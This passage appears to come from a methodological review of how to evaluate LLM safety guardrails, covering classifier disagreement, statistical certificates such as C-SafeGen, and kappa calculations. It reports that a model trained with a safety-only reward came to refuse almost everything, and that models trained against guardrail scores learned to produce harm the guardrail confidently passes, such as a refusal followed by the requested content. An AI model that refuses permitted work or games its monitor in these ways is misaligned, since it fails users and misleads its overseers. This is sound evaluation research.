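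Most of this change came from copyright, where the rate moved by 39.6 points. The rate moved by no more than 5.4 points in any other category. Zhang had no human labels, so the results don't show which wording is most accurate. Differences in wording are less likely to be a problem with Llama Guard, which has a fixed template, than with gpt-oss-safeguard, whose users write the policy themselves.

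Stable verdicts aren't always a good sign, since a guardrail that labels everything safe would pass every test in this section so far. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 judges, including Llama Guard, change their verdicts when they should. The judges mostly rated users' prompts. One rewritten policy made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. Another made even neutral information on a sensitive topic unsafe. On prompts in four languages, the new policies should have changed over 15% of verdicts, but only about 5% changed.

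Removing the policy hardly affected accuracy, which suggests that the judges mostly applied what they had learned in training. When Alloula and colleagues replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with the neutral labels 1 and 2, the judges followed the new definitions more than twice as well, so the failure evidently wasn't due to misunderstanding the definitions.

Irrelevant background information barely changed the judges' F1. This may not contradict the results with Wikipedia passages, because the added information was a short explanation of a term, and F1 can stay the same while individual verdicts change in opposite directions. Researchers can't predict from either result alone how a guardrail will treat the documents in their own system.

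### A test to run before comparing models

A researcher can run a small version of this test on the responses they plan to compare:

1. Choose the differences in form that separate the target models, such as bullet points, opening disclaimers or length.
2. Draw a random sample of responses and make a second version of each that differs only in that form. Removing formatting with a program is safer than asking a language model to rewrite the text.
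3. Score both versions with the same template, policy and threshold, and score the originals again to measure the noise floor.
4. Ask two people to label every pair whose verdict changed, mixed with a random sample of the other pairs. They shouldn't know the guardrail's verdicts. Remove the faulty rewrites they find, and if the unchanged pairs contain any, check the rest too.
5. Count the flips in each direction and apply McNemar's test, which asks whether one direction is more common than chance would explain.

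The net shift is the number of flips to "unsafe" minus the number of flips to "safe", divided by the number of pairs. With 312 pairs, 8 flips to "unsafe" and 23 to "safe", the shift is −4.8 percentage points. The exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.011, so chance is unlikely to explain the shift.

The number of pairs needed depends on the share of pairs that flip, f, and the size of the net shift, d. For an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the usual 5% significance level, the standard approximation is

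pairs = (1.96 × √f + 0.842 × √(f − d²))² ÷ d².

| Share of pairs that flip | Pairs needed to detect a 5-point shift |
|---|---|
| 5% (all in one direction) | 155 |
| 10% | 312 |
| 20% | 626 |

About 300 pairs is a sensible starting point. All of them must be harmful responses to detect a 5-point change in the false-negative rate. If the target model rarely produces harmful responses, collecting enough may require a set of attacks.

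Researchers who plan to report a mean risk score should also average the change in score over all pairs, because scores can shift without crossing the threshold. If the changes have a standard deviation of 0.2, 126 pairs are enough to detect a mean shift of 0.05.

A few pairs with the opposite design check that the guardrail's score changes at all. They keep the style but replace the harmful content with something harmless, so the score should fall clearly. If changing the form alone moves the flag rate by 5 points, a 5-point difference between two target models that differ in that form is not evidence that one is safer.

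## Using the score to select outputs and certify a system

A system can use a guardrail's risk scores to decide which text a target model keeps. Its developers can then score a sample of the finished outputs and calculate an upper limit on the average risk score, which they may publish as a safety guarantee. Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, do both with the same guardrail. They define the risk of a response y to a prompt x as

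risk(x, y) = 1 − G("safe" | x, y),

where G is the probability that the guardrail gives to "safe". For a guardrail with two labels, this is the same as the risk score. Kang, Chen and Li use Llama Guard 3 8B by default and ShieldGemma 9B for comparison.

### Writing an answer claim by claim

C-SafeGen checks an answer in pieces called claims, which are roughly sentences:

1. The target model writes until it is likely to end a sentence or a line, as long as the piece has reached a minimum length.
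2. The guardrail scores the prompt together with everything written so far.
3. The system keeps the new claim if the probability of "safe" exceeds that of "unsafe" by more than a set margin. Otherwise it deletes the claim, and the target model writes it again. With a margin of 0.8, the system deletes any claim that brings the risk score to 0.1 or more.
4. If the target model gets stuck, the system disturbs its stored intermediate results with random noise to produce more varied text.

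The main alternative is best-of-n selection, in which the target model writes n complete answers and the system keeps the safest. In Kang, Chen and Li's tests, choosing the best of ten took more than 40 seconds per prompt. C-SafeGen took about 7 seconds, or under 5 when it also reused the guardrail's earlier calculations, and had a lower mean risk.

Without the added noise, C-SafeGen doesn't generally produce the same mix of answers as drawing complete answers until the guardrail accepts one, although Kang, Chen and Li present a proof that it does. Suppose the target model starts half of its answers with sentence A and half with sentence B, and the guardrail accepts both. It then accepts every continuation of A but only a tenth of the continuations of B. Drawing complete answers would give ten A answers for every B answer. C-SafeGen would rewrite the second sentence of each B answer until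 one passed, so it would produce A and B equally often. It can keep a risky opening that the other method would usually drop. The certificates don't depend on this proof, because they are based on the text the system produces.

### Working out the bound

One certificate gives an upper limit on the average risk score of a system with fixed settings. The developers draw a sample of prompts, run the whole system on them and score the results, which are called calibration outputs. Suppose 100 calibration outputs have a mean score of 0.05. The true average over all such prompts could be higher, because the sample may have been lucky. For any possible true average b, the chance of a sample mean of a or less is at most

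exp(−n × h), where h = a × ln(a ÷ b) + (1 − a) × ln((1 − a) ÷ (1 − b)),

and n is the number of outputs. This is a version of Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any independent scores between 0 and 1.

| If the true average were | A sample mean of 0.05 or less would have a chance of at most |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 18.8% |
| 0.12 | 5.5% |
| 0.13 | 2.8% |

For 95% confidence, the bound is 0.122, the true average at which this chance falls to 5%. C-SafeGen also calculates a second bound from Bentkus's inequality and uses the lower of the two. Here the Bentkus bound is 0.117, so the developers can say with 95% confidence that the average risk score is at most about 0.12.

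A larger sample gives a tighter bound. With 1,000 outputs and the same mean, the bound would be about 0.07. With 100 outputs, it can't go below 0.03, even if every output scores 0. The outputs also have to be independent, so ten responses to each of ten prompts provide less information than one response to each of a hundred.

The theorem in *C-SafeGen* is worded as if the risk of a single output would stay below the bound with 95% probability, but the proof in the appendix uses inequalities for the average risk. If a tenth of outputs scored 0.5 and the rest scored 0, the true average would be 0.05. A bound of 0.12 on the average would be correct, but one output in ten would score far above it.

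The other certificate helps developers choose settings. They pick a maximum average risk, such as 0.10, test several margins and keep those whose bound is below the maximum. Testing more settings makes it more likely that one passes by luck, so each has to pass a stricter test. With ten settings, each needs 99.5% confidence instead of 95%, and the bound for a sample mean of 0.05 rises from 0.12 to 0.15.

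### Which guardrail produced which result

Kang, Chen and Li tested C-SafeGen on harmful requests from AdvBench and JailbreakBench, with added text optimised to break the target model's safety training. They compared it with ordinary generation, best-of-ten selection and three other defences. C-SafeGen had the lowest mean risk and the lowest bound, and the mean risk on test prompts stayed within the bounds. When they set a maximum risk of 0.10, the risk stayed below it in all the settings they tested, and larger margins gave lower risk.

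Kang, Chen and Li used ShieldGemma's scores to compare the methods. They don't say which guardrail they used in the tests of the 0.10 maximum or of running time, but it was presumably the default, Llama Guard 3. They report no experiment in which both guardrails score the same outputs. They also don't give the number of calibration outputs or the confidence level, so readers can't recalculate the bounds. They list one of the two target models as Llama-3.1-13B, but Meta released no Llama 3.1 model of that size.

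### From the guardrail's opinion to actual harm

C-SafeGen's certificate gives an upper bound on the average score that one guardrail would assign to the system's outputs, for prompts like those in the calibration sample. To estimate how many outputs are harmful, a reader also needs to know how often the guardrail is wrong. Suppose the guardrail gives a score of 1 to half of the harmful outputs and 0 to everything else. An average score of 0.05 then means that 10% of outputs are harmful, and a bound of 0.117 allows for up to about 23%. Poor calibration can also raise or lower the average score.

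The tests by Hu and by Eiras and colleagues showed that ShieldGemma could realistically miss half of the harm. JailbreakBench also includes requests about fraud and malware, which ShieldGemma's policies don't cover. The low ShieldGemma scores in the comparison of methods are therefore weak evidence that C-SafeGen's answers were harmless.

Kang, Chen and Li acknowledge in their appendix that the certificate depends heavily on the guardrail's quality and coverage, and that new kinds of queries or attacks could make the system less safe than certified. The conference abstract of *C-SafeGen* describes an extension to queries that arrive one after another, but the 2026 paper lists online certification as future work.

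### Steering and grading with the same guardrail

If a guardrail's error rates are known, a researcher can correct its average score for them. But the error rates change when the same guardrail has already steered the outputs. Suppose a target model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them harmful. The guardrail gives a score of 1 to 50 of the harmful answers and 0 to the rest of the 1,000. The system then replaces the 50 answers that scored 1 with safe ones.

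| | Harmful answers | Mean risk score | Upper bound (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 100 (10%) | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| After steering | 50 (5%) | 0 | 0.003 |

Steering has halved the harm, but the bound now suggests that the average risk is at most 0.3%, when 5% of answers are still harmful. Doubling the mean score gave the true share of harmful answers before steering, but now it gives zero because the guardrail misses all the remaining harm. The result would be worse if some of the replacement answers were also harmful and the guardrail missed them.

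Selecting from more answers can increase harm. In the worst case, the harmful answers that the guardrail misses get lower risk scores than every safe answer. If 2% of a target model's answers are of this kind, best-of-ten selection picks one 18% of the time, and best-of-fifty selection 64% of the time. Real guardrails probably don't rank their misses this badly. Kang, Chen and Li graded the selected answers only with guardrail scores, so their results can't show how often selection picks a harmful answer that the guardrail missed.

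### What other graders found after training

Better evidence comes from training a target model to produce text that a guardrail scores as safe. Alibaba's team trained a small chat model, Qwen3-4B, with Qwen3Guard's labels as the reward. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, they graded the result with WildGuard and a much larger general model, Qwen3-235B, to avoid using Qwen3Guard as the grader too. The table shows the results without step-by-step reasoning.

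| Reward in training | Unsafe according to WildGuard | Unsafe according to Qwen3-235B | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 35.3% | 52.5% | 12.9% |
| Safety only | 0.0% | 0.3% | 96.6% |
| Safety and helpfulness, with a penalty for refusals | 1.9% | 13.5% | 5.3% |

With safety as the only reward, the model learned to refuse almost everything. The combined reward fixed this, and training with it reduced unsafe answers by 95% according to WildGuard's labels but by 74% according to Qwen3-235B's. The paper reports no human labels that would show which figure is more accurate.

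In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) looked for harm that the training guardrail misses. They trained two chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the reward for a response to a harmful prompt was usually 1 minus the guardrail's risk score. The guardrail was Jev, a commercial classifier, in most runs and WildGuard in two. Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, also labelled the responses, but their labels did not affect the reward.

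The table shows the two WildGuard runs, with gpt-oss-120b's labels as the reference. "Confidently passed" means WildGuard assigned a probability of at least 99% to its "safe" verdict. The first row is calculated from the other two.

| Responses to harmful prompts | Run 1, first 50 steps | Run 1, steps 150–299 | Run 2, first 50 steps | Run 2, steps 150–299 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9.8% | 3.0% | 13.6% | 2.6% |
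| Harmful and confidently passed | 0.95% | 2.01% | 1.18% | 1.54% |
| Share of the harm confidently passed | 10% | 66% | 9% | 59% |

Training reduced total harm by more than two thirds in both runs, but the amount of harm that WildGuard confidently passed increased. The increase was statistically significant in the first run. Correcting WildGuard's results with its original miss rate would give an estimate that about 1.1% of the later responses in that run were harmful, instead of 3.0%.

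Most of the later responses in this group began with a refusal but then gave the requested content. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe, so someone using Qwen3Guard alone would have found no clear increase.

Training against Jev's scores went better. The share of responses that Qwen3Guard labelled harmful but Jev confidently passed fell in all 11 runs, from 1.48% to 0.54% in the main one. In most runs, though, Jev missed a larger share of the harm that remained.

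When Lee and colleagues replaced Jev's score with a yes-or-no reward, confidently passed harm rose from 2.4% to 3.9% in one run and from 2.0% to 3.7% in the other. The attack success rate on HarmBench still fell from 28.7% to about 16.5%, so the benchmark alone wouldn't have revealed the increase. The yes-or-no reward also gave the model less to learn from, because all eight responses to a harmful prompt got the same reward in 92% of cases, compared with 70–75% when the reward was the score itself.

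Human annotators found less harm than the reference models had. Two annotators read 60 responses from late in training that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged. Only 13.3% had a final label of harmful, although a third had been labeled harmful by at least one annotator. Lee and colleagues conclude that the reference models overstated Jev's confident misses by a factor of seven to nine. They had no human labels for the WildGuard runs, so the rise there may be overstated too.

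Using a second guardrail as a check also helps less than one might expect, because guardrails tend to miss the same harmful responses. On human-labelled responses from WildGuard's test set, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses and Llama Guard 3 passed 29. Both passed the same 15, compared with about 3 expected if their errors were independent. Among the late-training responses that Jev had confidently passed, people labelled ten as harmful, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one of the ten.

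A more accurate guardrail should reduce the problem. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) studied models trained against judges that decide whether an answer is correct. The more accurate the judge was at the start, the less the trained model could exploit it, with a rank correlation of −0.69 across 12 combinations of judge and model.

These results are only indirect evidence about C-SafeGen and best-of-n selection, because training can teach a model to write harmful text that the guardrail misses, while selection only chooses from what the model already writes. But both training and selection mainly remove harm that the guardrail detects, so both change its miss rate.

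### Certificates based on labelled examples

A certificate can cover actual errors if its calibration data have reference labels. In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) certify that a guardrail's rate of missed attacks stays below a chosen limit. Their guardrail is a general-purpose model with written instructions, and they look for instructions that let through as much harmless text as possible within that limit.

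In the simpler of their two procedures, an optimiser uses training data to write 20 sets of instructions. The researchers test each set on separate labelled examples and calculate an upper bound on its miss rate. They discard the sets whose bound is above the limit, then choose the remaining set that lets through the most harmless examples.

The test is stricter when there are fewer labelled attacks. With a 10% limit on missed attacks and 90% confidence across all 20 candidates, a candidate set of instructions can miss about 67 of the 903 attacks in BIPIA, a collection of texts with hidden instructions, and still pass. In a smaller collection of 149 attacks, it can miss only 5. The procedure could not certify any candidate in 4 of 12 settings. The other procedure, which uses test results to guide further rewriting but restricts how much they reveal, succeeded in all 12.

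Every certified guardrail stayed within its limit on new test data. Jawad and colleagues also repeated the second procedure on 50 random splits of BIPIA with a limit of 20%. The procedure certified a guardrail on 49 of the splits, and all 49 met the limit, with an average miss rate of 9%. But a strict limit can make a guardrail much less useful. With a limit of 10%, one certified guardrail let through only 58% of harmless texts.

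The guarantee doesn't cover attackers who keep trying variants until one gets through, which exploits the guardrail's errors much as best-of-n selection can. Jawad and colleagues tested this with 30 attacks and up to 100 variants of each. A guardrail from a standard optimiser let through at least one variant of 80% of the attacks, compared with at most 7% for a guardrail certified at the 10% limit.

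### When a target is out of reach

The bounds in *C-SafeGen* belong to conformal risk control, a family of methods that use a held-out sample to keep the average loss below a target with a stated confidence. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, studies when this is possible. The experiments cover tasks such as question answering, with losses measured against correct answers, and the system can withhold answers it is unsure of. If the average loss is μ before withholding and the target is α, the system must withhold at least

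(μ − α) ÷ (1 − α)

of its answers. The same formula applies to harm. If 20% of a target model's outputs are harmful and the target is 5%, the system has to withhold at least 15.8% of them, even with a perfect guardrail.

C-SafeGen rewrites answers instead of withholding them, so this minimum doesn't apply to it directly. But the comparison shows why a guardrail's score is easier to certify than actual performance. C-SafeGen can rewrite a claim until it passes its own grader. Kotte's systems had to match correct answers, and even the most successful method could certify only 80 of 716 configurations.

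Kotte's results do support the statistics behind C-SafeGen. Among 479 cases certified with the same pair of inequalities, the loss on test data exceeded the target in only 6, well within the 10% failure rate the method allows.

The guarantee can fail when the data change. When Kotte calibrated systems on one dataset and used them on another, the loss exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. These were difficult cases, with an average loss on the new data of at least 0.40 against a target of 0.10. A monitor given the correct answer for every output, including withheld ones, met the target in all 16. A safety certificate has the same problem when a new attack makes harmful outputs more common, and developers rarely have the labels for every output that such a monitor needs.

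### The case for certifying a guardrail's score

Guardrail-based certificates are cheap enough to use routinely. Lee and colleagues paid $0.14 to rescore 4,324 items when a new version of Jev came out. At that price, developers can afford to score thousands of calibration outputs and repeat the test whenever they change the target model or its settings. If the guardrail's weights are public, outsiders can also check the result on the same outputs.

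Human labels are slower to collect than guardrail scores, and annotators can disagree. The two who checked the Jev runs had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.21, and another team might have used a different standard for what counts as unsafe. A guardrail at least applies the same policy in the same way each time it scores the same text.

These are good reasons to certify a guardrail's score, if developers describe the result accurately. For example, they could report with 95% confidence that their system's average risk score from Llama Guard 3 8B, under its default policy, is at most 0.12 on prompts drawn from a named set. That result helps developers spot when an update makes the system worse. It is less useful for comparing a system steered by Llama Guard 3 with one that isn't, because the steered system has an advantage when Llama Guard 3 is also the grader.

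To support a claim about harm, developers need people to label outputs from the final system, after all steering and training. If those people find nothing harmful in 300 randomly chosen outputs, the developers can say with 95% confidence that at most 1% of the system's outputs are harmful by the labelers' standards. This calculation doesn't use the guardrail's scores, so the guardrail's blind spots can't affect the result.

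## Running several guardrails on the same outputs and measuring disagreement

Before paying for human labels, a researcher can learn something about a guardrail's errors by running a second guardrail on the same outputs. If the two disagree about a response, either one of them is wrong or they define harm differently. Disagreement is easy to measure because it requires no reference labels, but working out the reason for it takes more effort.

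### The procedure

1. Freeze the outputs. Generate the target model's responses once, store them with their prompts, and give every guardrail the same stored text. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of how much guardrails add to a model's own refusals, rescored stored responses with three further judges. Any change in the attack success rate therefore came from the judge.
2. Run each guardrail with its own template, default policy and usual threshold. If the prompts are attacks, decide whether the guardrails will see the disguised prompt or the plain request behind it, and use the same version for all of them.
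3. Convert the verdicts to a common form, usually "safe" or "unsafe" for the response. Settle in advance how to treat ShieldGemma's several policies, Qwen3Guard's "Controversial" label and WildGuard's three verdicts.
4. Calculate each guardrail's flag rate on the responses that all of them labelled, and report how many responses lack a verdict.
5. For each pair of guardrails, count the four combinations of labels and calculate agreement and Cohen's kappa.
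6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for each harm category, language and target model.
7. If the guardrails give risk scores, calculate the rank correlation too.

The usual rank correlation is Spearman's. The researcher ranks the outputs by each guardrail's score and takes the difference, d, between each output's two ranks. If no scores are tied,

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1)),

where n is the number of outputs. Suppose one guardrail gives five responses scores of 0.10, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.90, and another gives the same responses 0.01, 0.04, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.70. Only two neighbouring ranks differ, so the correlation is 0.9. But at a threshold of 0.5, the first guardrail flags two responses and the second flags one.

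When most outputs are safe, the rank correlation between two guardrails' scores mainly reflects how they order the safe responses, where the difference between a score of 0.0001 and one of 0.0002 is meaningless. A scatter plot of the scores shows whether the guardrails agree about the risky responses.

### From four counts to kappa

Two guardrails that both label most responses "safe" will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

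kappa = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) published the counts needed for this calculation in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*. They studied whether KV cache quantization, a common way to save memory by storing a model's record of earlier text less precisely, makes the model comply with harmful requests. They used WildGuard to label each response as a refusal or not, and checked 200 of its labels with Llama Guard 3.

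| | Llama Guard 3: refused | Llama Guard 3: complied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard: refused | 128 | 7 | 135 |
| WildGuard: complied | 7 | 58 | 65 |
| Total | 135 | 65 | 200 |

The guardrails agreed on 186 of the 200 responses, or 93%. Each labelled 67.5% of responses as refusals, so by chance they would both label 45.6% of responses "refused" (0.675 × 0.675) and 10.6% "complied" (0.325 × 0.325). Expected agreement is therefore 56.1%, and kappa is (0.930 − 0.561) ÷ (1 − 0.561) = 0.84.

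With 200 responses, this estimate has some sampling error. An approximate standard error is

√(agreement × (1 − agreement) ÷ n) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance),

which is 0.041 here, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.76 to 0.92. If the sample contains several responses to each prompt, the true uncertainty is larger.

The disagreements split evenly, seven each way, so neither guardrail was stricter overall. But the two labels don't mean quite the same thing, because Xu and colleagues compared WildGuard's refusal label with Llama Guard's safety label and counted "safe" as "refused". A harmless answer that wasn't a refusal could therefore count as a disagreement. On a separate set of 200 responses, two people agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.89, and WildGuard agreed with their final labels almost as closely, with a kappa of 0.86.

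### When nearly all the labels are the same

Kappa depends on how common harm is as well as on how often the guardrails agree. Xu and colleagues chose a mixed sample, about a third of which WildGuard had labelled "complied". Llama Guard agreed with 94.8% of WildGuard's "refused" labels and 89.2% of its "complied" labels. If those two percentages had stayed the same but WildGuard had labelled only 2% of responses "complied", kappa would have been 0.38 instead of 0.84.

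In *MUSE*, a platform for testing chat models that accept images and sound, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared WildGuard with GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model acting as a judge, on 1,175 responses to plain harmful requests. The two agreed 98.3% of the time, but kappa was only 0.65 because the target models refused nearly everything. These figures imply that chance alone would produce about 95% agreement.

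| Comparison | Labelled complied or harmful | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, actual sample | 33% and 33% | 93% | 56% | 0.84 |
| The same guardrails, recalculated for rare compliance | 2% and 7% | 95% | 91% | 0.38 |
| WildGuard and GPT-5.2 | about 2% and 3% | 98% | about 95% | 0.65 |

Despite the 98.3% agreement, WildGuard passed about half of the harmful responses (those that GPT-5.2 counted as full compliance). GPT-5.2 counted roughly 3% of responses, or about 36, as full compliance. The two disagreed on about 20 responses, and WildGuard flagged only two of those, so it passed about 18 of the 36.

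A simpler figure for rare harm is positive agreement, which ignores the responses that both labellers passed:

positive agreement = 2 × (flagged by both) ÷ (flagged by the first + flagged by the second).

It is 0.89 for the cache study and about 0.65 for WildGuard and GPT-5.2. When flags are rare, kappa and positive agreement are nearly equal, so a low kappa in a mostly safe dataset means the labellers flagged different responses.

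When very few responses are flagged, a single verdict can change kappa a lot. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) had Llama Guard 3 and two general-purpose models with 70 to 72 billion parameters label 200 responses from Llama 3.1 8B in each of several scenarios. Average kappa was 0.89 for requests that mixed languages, 0.83 for jailbreaks, 0.72 for changes of persona, and only 0.44 when the user pressed the model to agree with them.

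In that last scenario, the panel labeled only 1% of the 200 responses unsafe, and the judges disagreed on six. The two general models had a kappa of 0.80 with each other, but only 0.24 and 0.28 with Llama Guard. These figures are consistent with the general models flagging three and two responses, and Llama Guard flagging five, only one of which the general models also flagged. If Llama Guard had also flagged the other response that both general models flagged, its kappa with the model that flagged two would have risen from 0.28 to 0.49. The low average is therefore weak evidence of how these judges would treat a larger number of unsafe responses.

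Li and colleagues treat an average kappa below 0.6 as a warning that the judges are measuring different things. A fixed limit works poorly when harm is rare. In one scenario, all three pairs of judges had a kappa of exactly 1.00. Li and colleagues call this result degenerate and don't count it as evidence of independent agreement. If two guardrails give every response the same single label, kappa is undefined because its formula becomes 0 ÷ 0.

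Researchers who expect few unsafe outputs can add responses to attacks until each guardrail has flagged several dozen outputs. They should then report that kappa was computed on this enriched sample, and calculate the flag rate from the original sample.

### Similar totals, different responses

Two guardrails can have similar overall flag rates and still flag different things. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, found this while testing whether giving a chat model documents to read makes it less safe. They used 346 harmful questions in 20 categories, written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 so that a Wikipedia article could answer each one. Five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters (versions of Gemma, Llama, Ministral, Phi and Qwen) answered every question under four conditions:

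- without documents;
- with an article that contained the answer;
- with articles on the same topic that didn't contain it;
- with random harmless articles.

Three guardrails labelled the resulting 6,920 responses. For Llama Guard 3, the label was its usual verdict, and for WildGuard, it was the verdict on whether the response was harmful. For the smallest version of ShieldGemma, which has 2 billion parameters, a response counted as unsafe if its score on any of the four policies was above 0.5.

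Overall, Llama Guard flagged 14.1% of responses, ShieldGemma 16.9% and WildGuard 19.6%. Kappa was 0.66 for Llama Guard and WildGuard, but only 0.47 and 0.48 for the two pairs that included ShieldGemma. These figures imply that Llama Guard and ShieldGemma gave the same label to about 86% of responses, but Llama Guard flagged only about half of the responses that ShieldGemma flagged. The results by category explain much of this disagreement.

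| Category | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma 2B | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Assault | 8.2% | 26.0% | 23.0% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |
| Terrorism | 14.2% | 29.2% | 18.5% |
| Hate speech | 15.5% | 16.5% | 25.0% |
| All categories | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% |

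ShieldGemma flagged one of the 400 responses about fraud, while Llama Guard flagged 59 and WildGuard flagged 65. ShieldGemma has no policy on fraud, but it flagged more responses about weapons and terrorism than the others. These differences roughly cancelled out in the totals. ShieldGemma would have been the most lenient of the three on a benchmark about fraud and the strictest on one about chemical weapons.

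Differences in policy don't explain every gap between the guardrails. Llama Guard flagged 8.2% of the responses about assault and WildGuard flagged 23.0%, although both cover violence. Each full category has only 20 questions, so a few unusual ones could shift its rates.

Despite these disagreements, the guardrails showed broadly the same trends across models and conditions. By majority vote, unsafe responses were most common when the model had an article containing the answer, and least common when it had random articles. Articles on the same topic without the answer had little effect on most models but clearly increased unsafe responses from Qwen. Indira Saravanan and Fraser judged from a chart that the trends were similar, without measuring the similarity, and the effect of supplying the answer was large, so their result is weaker evidence that guardrails would agree about small effects.

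### Nearly unrelated verdicts in a Bengali audit

Guardrails disagreed much more in *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (Islam, Lia and colleagues, 2026), a study of harms specific to Bangladesh. In the study, 18 models answered 879 prompts on subjects such as dowry violence and mobile-payment fraud. The prompts came in five styles, two in English and three in Bengali. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each of the 15,822 responses as a refusal, general information about law or policy, partly harmful or fully harmful. The last two labels counted as unsafe.

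Agreement between people gives a standard for judging agreement between guardrails. Two native speakers labelled 300 of the responses, and their kappa was 0.586 when the labels were safe or unsafe, but only 0.286 with all four labels. Claude's kappa was 0.666 with one speaker and 0.557 with the other. Two guardrails with a kappa of about 0.6 on such responses would agree with each other about as much as these two people did.

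OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard met that standard, with a kappa of 0.667 against Claude's labels. Llama Guard 4 had a kappa of 0.014 against Claude's labels and 0.102 against gpt-oss-safeguard. The table compares both guardrails' flag rates with Claude's labels in each style.

| Prompt style | At least partly harmful (Claude) | Flagged by gpt-oss-safeguard | Fully harmful (Claude) | Flagged by Llama Guard 4 |
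|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, direct | 50.4% | 54.0% | 18.7% | 18.9% |
| English, from a researcher | 53.4% | 59.9% | 20.8% | 3.3% |
| Bengali, news report | 63.3% | 74.4% | 13.5% | 22.4% |
| Bengali, casual | 45.8% | 53.3% | 7.7% | 20.1% |
| Bengali, from an official | 55.7% | 69.4% | 14.0% | 11.2% |

Islam and colleagues attribute the gap to different thresholds. Llama Guard 4 flagged 15.4% of responses, close to the 15.8% that Claude rated fully harmful, while gpt-oss-safeguard seemed to flag partly harmful responses too. This explanation fits gpt-oss-safeguard, whose flag rates rank the five styles in the same order as Claude's broader measure.

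A stricter standard for harm doesn't explain Llama Guard 4's results. If it had been stricter than Claude about what counts as harm but otherwise agreed, nearly all its flags would have fallen on responses Claude considered at least partly harmful, and kappa would have been about 0.27. The actual kappa implies that Llama Guard 4 flagged about 16% of the responses Claude called unsafe and 15% of those Claude called safe. It also flagged the fewest responses in the style where Claude found the most fully harmful ones. The similar totals therefore look like a coincidence.

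Language can't be the whole explanation either, because Llama Guard 4's lowest flag rate was on English prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all the same responses and had a kappa of 0.787 with Claude, so other models could classify them consistently. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) also found substantial agreement among three general-purpose judges on 9,450 responses in a multilingual test, with a Fleiss's kappa (a version for more than two labellers) of 0.750.

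The Bengali audit doesn't report kappa by language, so it can't show whether Llama Guard 4 did better in English. The comparisons also cover only part of the data (12,279 responses for Llama Guard 4 and 10,207 for gpt-oss-safeguard). A kappa this close to zero can come from a technical mistake, such as a wrong template or labels matched to the wrong responses, so researchers who get this result should check for such mistakes first.

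### Finding the cause of a disagreement

Some disagreement is normal. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found only moderate positive correlations between the verdicts of every pair of judges it compared, even when the judges had the same style. The table lists the main causes of disagreement and what a researcher would see for each.

| Cause | Observation that points to it |
|---|---|
| Different policies | Disagreements cluster in categories that one policy leaves out, and shrink when both guardrails apply the same policy |
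| Different thresholds | One guardrail flags nearly everything the other flags and more, and kappa rises when the thresholds are set to give equal flag rates |
| Partial compliance | The disputed responses mostly hedge or give part of the answer, and kappa rises when partial answers count differently |
| Language | Guardrails agree on the original responses but disagree on accurate translations of them |
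| Plain error | A guardrail gives the wrong label under its own policy |

Guardrail errors are easiest to identify when the correct label is obvious. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) used Llama Guard 3 to recheck 5,040 responses that a Qwen model had labelled. Llama Guard flagged 45% of the empty responses, in line with the earlier results on blank responses, so the study changed those labels to "safe".

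Llama Guard also flagged refusals that named the harm, such as one that declined to help make a firearm untraceable. These flags look like errors too, because Llama Guard's policy covers responses that enable, encourage or endorse a crime, and such a refusal does none of these. The study instead treats them as a difference in scope, since its Qwen judge flagged only responses that provided harmful content. To tell errors from differences in policy, someone has to read the disputed responses and apply each guardrail's policy to them. If each verdict is correct under its own guardrail's policy, the disagreement comes from the policies.

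If two guardrails disagree because their thresholds differ, most disagreements should be responses that the stricter one flags and the other doesn't. With risk scores, the researcher can test this by choosing thresholds at which both guardrails flag the same share of responses, say 10%, and recalculating kappa. If kappa stays low, the guardrails rank the responses differently and no threshold can make them agree. Equal flag rates are useful only for this test, because they remove any real difference in strictness.

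*MUSE* includes a clear test for partial compliance, because its GPT-5.2 judge separates full compliance from incomplete answers that are still useful for causing harm. WildGuard flagged 59% of 290 responses to multi-turn attacks. The table shows what happened when Wang and colleagues changed which of the judge's labels counted as harmful. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

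| Counted as harmful by GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2's rate | Kappa with WildGuard | Flagged only by WildGuard | Flagged only by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 35% | 0.28 | 31% | 7% |
| Full or partial compliance | 69% | 0.53 | 6% | 16% |

Counting partial compliance nearly doubled kappa, so much of the original disagreement came from the judge's threshold for compliance. The two still disagreed on 22% of responses, which needs another explanation. People also find it hard to tell full compliance from partial compliance. Two annotators who labelled 50 responses had a kappa of 0.56 when only full compliance counted and 0.69 when partial compliance counted too.

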